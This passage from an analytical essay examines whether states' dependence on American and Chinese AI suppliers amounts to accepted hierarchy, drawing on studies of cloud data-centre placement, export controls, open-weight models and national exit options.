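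The techno-hegemony argument gives companies a larger role. Techno-hegemony is international dominance based on control of technologies that other states need. In the book *The Rulers*, Cecilia Rikap calls Amazon, Google and Microsoft "cloud hegemons" that dominate the production of knowledge. Almost every other firm has to pay them "intellectual rents" to compete, and Rikap thinks they can control nearly every organisation and nation that relies on AI. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* adds that most companies and even states that tried to do without them gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind. The rents seem real, but the claim that the companies rule is harder to reconcile with the events of June 2026, when one letter from a cabinet secretary made a company valued at $965 billion withdraw its best products the same evening.

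Writers on digital colonialism compare this dependence to that of colonies. In a 2019 article on South Africa, Michael Kwet argues that American corporations own the software, hardware and network connections that other societies rely on, and use them to extract rents and data. He says intelligence agencies in rich countries use the same companies to spy on poorer ones. Kwet also argues that American elites have persuaded people elsewhere to accept their idea of what a digital society should look like, which he calls tech hegemony.

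This last claim is the most awkward for Lake. On this view, people in the dependent country do accept the arrangement, but their acceptance is weak evidence of authority because the stronger side produced it. Even a poll showing that most South Africans welcome American technology would not establish authority. But then both resistance and contentment can count as signs of domination. To be persuasive, the argument needs evidence of how the suppliers shaped opinion, for instance through schools that teach only one company's software, and of what people might otherwise have preferred.

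### The N-2 problem

García-Herrero and Dutta give the most systematic account of why dependent states cannot simply leave. They argue that only the United States and China can come close to controlling the whole AI production chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Every other state, they argue, depends on one or both of them, and either can exploit this with little or no warning. Their examples include China's 2025 rare-earth controls, which required licences even for foreign-made products with traces of Chinese material.

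The name adapts the "N-1" problem in monetary economics, where every country but one has to live with the leading country's currency. García-Herrero and Dutta give three reasons to think dependence on AI is worse than dependence on the dollar.

They say dependence on AI goes deeper than dependence on a reserve currency, which mainly serves cross-border payments, because AI is becoming part of public administration, health care, logistics and defence, often before policymakers notice. This is plausible as a forecast, but the June order is a poor test of it. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, few organisations had Mythos 5, and Anthropic's older models stayed online, so the order did not show what happens when a tax office loses a system it has used for ten years. The comparison also understates how much countries depend on a reserve currency. A country that cannot make dollar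 payments may struggle to import fuel and medicine, which would soon affect its hospitals.

García-Herrero and Dutta also argue that AI is much harder to replace than the dollar. A state can price its trade in another currency fairly easily, they say, but it cannot quickly rebuild the models, cloud services and chips that its courts and hospitals rely on. The claim about currency is doubtful. A country can leave the dollar only to the extent that its trading partners will accept something else, and García-Herrero and Dutta themselves describe coordination among dependent states as difficult. A ministry, by contrast, can change its AI model without anyone else's agreement.

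Chips and cloud services are difficult for the ministry to replace, but models often are not. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. The gap is wider in cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The assessment set 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code runs, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 tasks on average.

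Their remaining reason is that time is short. Supply contracts, rules and data systems are becoming established within a few years, while the dollar's dominance took decades to consolidate. For frontier models, rising costs support their argument. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much with each passing year.

The deadline for building less ambitious alternatives looks less strict. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Satellite navigation is an encouraging precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, long after the world had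 come to rely on GPS. But a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation system remains useful for many years.

This leaves more time for García-Herrero and Dutta's remedy, a shared reserve of compute, than for catching up with the leaders. The reserve would still need good models to run on it, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If Beijing stopped further releases, other countries could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would become less and less useful against attackers with newer models.

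## What divides the two views and what the evidence shows

Both sides agree that most states depend on foreign AI, but they disagree about whether those states accept their suppliers' conditions as rightful. Most of the evidence on this is indirect and concerns which countries rely on which supplier, who decides to withhold a model, and how hard it is for a customer to leave.

### Consent when there are few alternatives

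Lake reads a country's long failure to diversify its trade as tacit acceptance of its main partner's influence. That inference holds only if the country had alternatives. In AI there are few. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China.

Some governments have also tried to diversify and failed. France launched a "sovereign cloud" project in 2009, but it never gained traction and closed in 2020, according to *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025). By Lake's reasoning, France's continued use of American cloud services would count as acceptance, even though France spent eleven years trying to avoid them.

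More governments are now objecting openly. Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) republished from World Politics Review, notes that the Dutch parliament passed eight motions in March 2025 to reduce reliance on American technology companies. In July that year the African Union's legislative body called for a sovereign digital and AI future. Motions and declarations are easy to make, but they are still open objections, and tacit acceptance requires silence.

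In June 2024 the US Treasury made American cloud companies cut off all their clients in Russia. Duffy thinks these sanctions had a foundation of legitimacy in long-standing alliances, shared ideology and international law. As with the sanctions against Cuba that Lake cites, other members of the order supported the punishment.

Duffy argues that foreign governments now have much less faith that Washington will respect such a foundation. One European minister said that Europeans had always known their dependence on American companies was a risk, but "never thought the United States would be a threat".

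This is thin evidence of a general fall in trust. It consists mostly of conversations with unnamed observers, held about a year into President Trump's second term, and includes no measurement of trust over time. Distrusting one administration is also different from rejecting American leadership. A political analyst in the Gulf told Duffy that the problem was an "erratic strongman", not a strongman. Someone with that complaint might accept a ruler's right to lead but think the ruler is leading badly. Lake's theory allows for such complaints as long as the ruler keeps providing order.

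To settle the question, researchers would need to see what a dependent state does when it no longer benefits from obeying. Suppose Huawei could offer the United Arab Emirates as many good chips as Nvidia does. If the Emirates still honoured the limits on collaboration with China that they accepted from Washington, they would probably regard those limits as binding. If they dropped the limits within months, they had accepted them only in exchange for chips. Another good sign of authority would be several partners punishing a member that resold restricted chips, even though doing so hurt their own interests.

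### Whether AI dependence follows alliances

If American authority over defence extends to technology, countries under American protection should favour American suppliers even when they trade more with China. The best available test is the study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, although it covers cloud data centres in general, not AI specifically.

In October 2023, they counted the "availability zones" of the three largest American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and the three largest Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). A zone is roughly one to three large, connected data centres. Outside the United States and mainland China, they found 316 zones in 37 countries, counting Hong Kong as a country. The American companies owned 219 and the Chinese companies 97.

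They then used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a zone belonged to an American company. The first two predictors were the ratio of a country's imports from the United States to those from China, and the same ratio for exports. The third was security cooperation, scored 1 for NATO members and US-designated major non-NATO allies, −1 for members and observers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (and Hong Kong), and 0 for the rest. The fourth was whether the country had been on the opposite side of a militarized dispute from either power since 1990. The table gives their coefficients, with standard errors in brackets, for a one-standard-deviation change in each predictor.

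| Predictor | Simpler model | Model with a separate term for each country |
|---|---|---|
| Imports, US relative to China | 0.38 (0.16) | 0.53 (0.40) |
| Exports, US relative to China | 0.15 (0.19) | −0.01 (0.39) |
| Security cooperation with the US, not China | 0.30 (0.12) | 0.51 (0.32) |
| Conflict with the US, not China | −0.40 (0.14) | −0.54 (0.36) |

In the simpler model, a one-standard-deviation shift toward American imports multiplies the odds that a zone is American by about 1.46 (e^0.38). The same shift in cooperation multiplies the odds by 1.35, and the same shift in conflict multiplies them by 0.67. Trade and security together explain more of the variation than either does alone.

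Lehdonvirta and colleagues pay most attention to conflict. They find that countries in conflict with a great power tend to have fewer of its data centres, when they should have more if the great powers were pushing data centres into countries they also pressure militarily. Taiwan, for example, imports much more from China than from the United States, yet had only American zones. They conclude that economic forces and the dependent countries' own strategic choices are more likely explanations than great-power rivalry.

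This gives Lake's theory some support, since the exchange he describes requires subordinates to choose. But a government may keep its data away from an enemy out of prudence alone, without thinking that its ally has any right to give it orders.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears in the simpler model. All four predictors describe countries, so the study has 37 independent cases, not 316. Once the model includes a term for each country, no predictor is statistically significant. Lehdonvirta and colleagues prefer the simpler model because the sample is small for the fuller one and violates one of its assumptions. That criticism is fair, but the simpler model fits poorly. Its residual deviance is 110 on 32 degrees of freedom, more than three times what a well-fitting model would leave. The usual rough correction for this nearly doubles the standard errors, and then none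 of the simpler model's predictors is significant either. The directions of the effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is only suggestive.

Individual cases also complicate the story. Thailand is a major non-NATO ally but had only Chinese zones. The study cites Sweden as an example of a NATO member with only American zones, but Sweden joined the alliance in March 2024, five months after the count, so its American data centres cannot have been a result of its membership.

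The Digital Dependence Index covers more than the cloud. In *Global structures of digital dependence and the rise of technopoles* (2025), Mayer and Lu use it to compare countries on hardware, platforms and patents. They find high and increasing dependence, with the United States and China as "technopoles" that have significant autonomy and great potential to use technology as a weapon. The index measures how much countries depend on foreign technology, not whether they accept anyone's authority. It would be useful alongside repeated counts of data centres, chips and model contracts. If countries moved toward American suppliers only after accepting more American control of their defence, that would be much better evidence that one kind of hierarchy leads to the other. Lake's null result for economic hierarchy is a reason not to assume that it does.

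Lake's own method suggests another measure. Purely as an illustration, take his formula for independent alliances and replace allies with AI suppliers:

AI dependence on the United States = 1 ÷ (1 + number of the country's AI suppliers outside American jurisdiction)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the country itself, which Lake also counts as its own ally. A country that buys only from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft scores 1. Adding the French developer Mistral lowers its score to 1/2, and then adding Alibaba lowers it to 1/3.

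Such an index can easily go wrong. A single ministry's trial contract with Mistral would halve the score even if 99% of the country's computing stayed with American companies. If Mistral's models run on Nvidia chips, the new supplier would still be partly within Washington's reach. A country that uses no AI would also score 1, unless the index gave it a zero, as Lake does for countries with no American alliance.

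A better index would measure each supplier's share of the work at each layer and score a country by the layer where it is most exposed. But Nvidia's share of the chip market is so large that nearly every country would score close to the maximum, so the index could not explain why some governments comply with American conditions and others resist.

### Whether the state or the company rules

In Lake's theory, both parties to the bargain are states, but companies also withhold AI on their own initiative. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused model launches as a voluntary safety measure. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). After training each model that advances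 the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

A foreign government that wants the newest model for its cyber defence is no better off when a company, rather than a cabinet secretary, decides who gets it. Still, Anthropic demanded nothing of any foreign state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for legislation that would bind companies like his own, including risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside them, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. Asking for such laws is hardly claiming a right to rule, although customers abroad would have to accept whatever pace Washington and the companies agreed on.

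Competition also limits what one company can withhold. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so a customer who cannot get Anthropic's next model may soon get something similar from a rival. But the US government can bind all of them at once. Duffy recounts that within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle stopped taking new Russian customers but kept serving existing ones. They served those customers until the Treasury's order two years later, which had a severe effect because every key American provider had to comply.

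The companies can also act independently of the state. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies don't depend on any one location, so they can choose where to build for commercial reasons and are harder to coerce through operating licences. According to Duffy, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together account for more than 70% of international undersea cable capacity, up from less than 10% just over a decade ago. Decisions on that scale affect which countries get good infrastructure, even without a government order.

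The two kinds of control may be merging. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have given the US government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. They add that a June 2026 executive order created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. A foreign customer who is turned away may not be able to tell whether the developer or the government made the decision.

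Companies have held state-like power before. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), Yew, Creasey and colleagues compare AI companies with the American and British oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Concession agreements gave the oil companies exclusive rights to land, along with some of the control over territory that normally belongs to a state. Technology companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and Yew and colleagues fear that this lets the sellers define what sovereignty means.

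They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because the oil companies came to obtain a resource and AI companies claim to supply one. This difference leaves the AI companies' customers in a weaker position than the oil-producing countries, which could eventually nationalise the industry because the oil was under their own soil. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would get ageing chips and no new models.

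The most informative cases are those where a company and its government want different things for a foreign customer. The June 2026 order was one, and the government prevailed within hours. Lake's theory would have more difficulty if Washington pressed Anthropic to release a new model to an ally and the company successfully refused, because the theory would then need to treat companies as holders of power in their own right.

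### Whether dependent states can leave

Russia is an example of leaving without preparation. By Duffy's figures, it needs 30,000 new data-centre racks a year but was expected to add only 4,600 in 2025. Its companies improvised with Russian software and custom-built workarounds. In July 2025, hackers exploited weaknesses in this mix of systems at the airline Aeroflot, which had to cancel dozens of flights. A country that was not at war and planned its departure would do better, but it would still need alternatives to the foreign technology.

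**Open-weight models** are the cheapest option. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building the infrastructure to run such models for government and critical services would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting one to a national language would cost less than ten million. But a country also needs chips to run the models, and these usually come from abroad. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it.

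Kimi K3 would also be a weak substitute in cyber defence. The British and American assessment tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Although this was a test of attack, defenders need much the same skill to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

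Washington may also try to control this alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July 2026 that it was considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models, a move that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly opposed. They advise keeping copies of the weights domestically, with enough computing capacity to run them, instead of relying on a hosted service. This seems sensible whatever Washington decides, since storing a copy costs very little.

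**Chinese suppliers** offer a complete alternative in principle, but they are short of chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, or about 12% at the top of the interval. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

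One site is a poor guide to a country's total capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States, which is a much smaller gap. China's main problem is chips rather than electricity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

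Chinese companies therefore also depend on foreign compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they will have remote access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips in foreign clouds by the end of 2027. That supply may shrink. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, says that Washington and American AI companies moved in November 2026 to block such rentals. They also moved to block chip smuggling and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese models, according to Parekh.

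CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if looser American export controls let China buy three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China could build data centres around the world that compete with American ones. American export policy therefore partly determines whether a country in Africa or Southeast Asia has a serious Chinese alternative.

**Sovereign cloud products** are sold as a way to gain local control without changing supplier. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reports that Nvidia offers "AI Factories" in more than 25 countries, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell clouds that run disconnected from their global networks or have legal protections against foreign demands for data. These products provide local hosting and help with regulation, but they change the form of dependence on American companies without ending it. Few of the smaller national suppliers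 are fully domestic either, since most use Nvidia chips, American cloud partners or foreign models.

A disconnected cloud protects the customer against some dangers better than others. It should make remote surveillance and a sudden shutdown much harder, but it does little to prevent gradual pressure, because the customer still needs its American supplier for updates and replacement chips.

**Pooled compute** is García-Herrero and Dutta's proposed remedy for the N-2 problem. They argue that it would make dependence reversible, though it wouldn't end it. A coalition with enough shared capacity to keep critical services running could get through a cutoff and negotiate to regain access. The EU's EuroHPC programme, whose machines include Europe's first exascale system, JUPITER in Germany, shows that countries can share supercomputers under joint rules.

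In early 2026, Europe was still inviting expressions of interest in the larger AI "gigafactories" it wants. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that each would have about 100,000 imported processors, while Colossus 2 has some 550,000. García-Herrero and Dutta also admit that a member that builds enough capacity of its own will be tempted to stop sharing it, and they do not say how to prevent this.

Even so, a modest pool would make a loss of access gradual instead of sudden, which would give its members time to bargain. Chips already installed in Finland or Germany keep working after an export ban, while access to a hosted model can end the same day.

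Nobody will know how well any of these options works until a government tries it under realistic conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests in which security-critical services switch from foreign models to open-weight models run domestically. A government could go further by running its tax office on the fallback models for a month and publishing what failed. Success there would not show that the models are good enough for cyber defence, where they are furthest behind.
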